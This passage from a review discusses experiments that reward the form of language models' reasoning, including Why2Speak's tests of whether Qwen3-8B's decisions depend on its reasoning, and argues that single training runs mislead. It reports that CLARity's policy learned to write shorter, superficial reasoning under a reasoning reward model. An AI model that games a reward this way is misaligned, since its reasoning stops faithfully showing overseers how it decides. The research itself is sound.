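Rewards for the form of the reasoning have had mixed results. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) rewarded a model for using words that signal logical structure or technical analysis. Removing this reward lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 75.2%, a drop about as large as the difference between the two tests of one policy in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. In *CLARity* (2025), applying a reward model for reasoning throughout training, instead of only after a first stage, taught the policy to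 write shorter and more superficial reasoning, and a separate judge rated this reasoning lower.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded a model for depending on its own reasoning. The model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. One training version gave a reward of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The other raised the reward for a right decision to 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision.

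The extra reward made no clear difference to the decisions. The average F1 score for speaking and staying silent was 0.536 before training, 0.520 with the accuracy reward, and 0.549 and 0.500 with two versions of the extra reward. AUROC also barely changed. It was 0.637 before training, 0.640 with the accuracy reward and 0.622 with the first version of the extra reward. Training mainly made the model speak more often, so it missed fewer chances to help but interrupted more.

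Mendi and Bent also measured how much the decisions depended on the content of the reasoning. They either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length, then calculated how much more often the decision changed with the filler than with the first half of the real reasoning. The difference was 0.126 for the untrained model. It was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 in three runs with the accuracy reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 in three runs with the bonus.

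The averages are about 0.03 and 0.08, but the runs with the accuracy reward alone span 0.18. All six results, including the negative one, were statistically significant when tested across conversations. A researcher with one run per reward could therefore have concluded that the bonus either increased or reduced dependence on reasoning. Researchers need several training runs of each reward to compare them, because testing one run on more questions doesn't show how much another run would differ. The tables for the translation and scientific-argument experiments give no spread across runs for each combination of rewards, so some of their gains and losses may also be due to chance.
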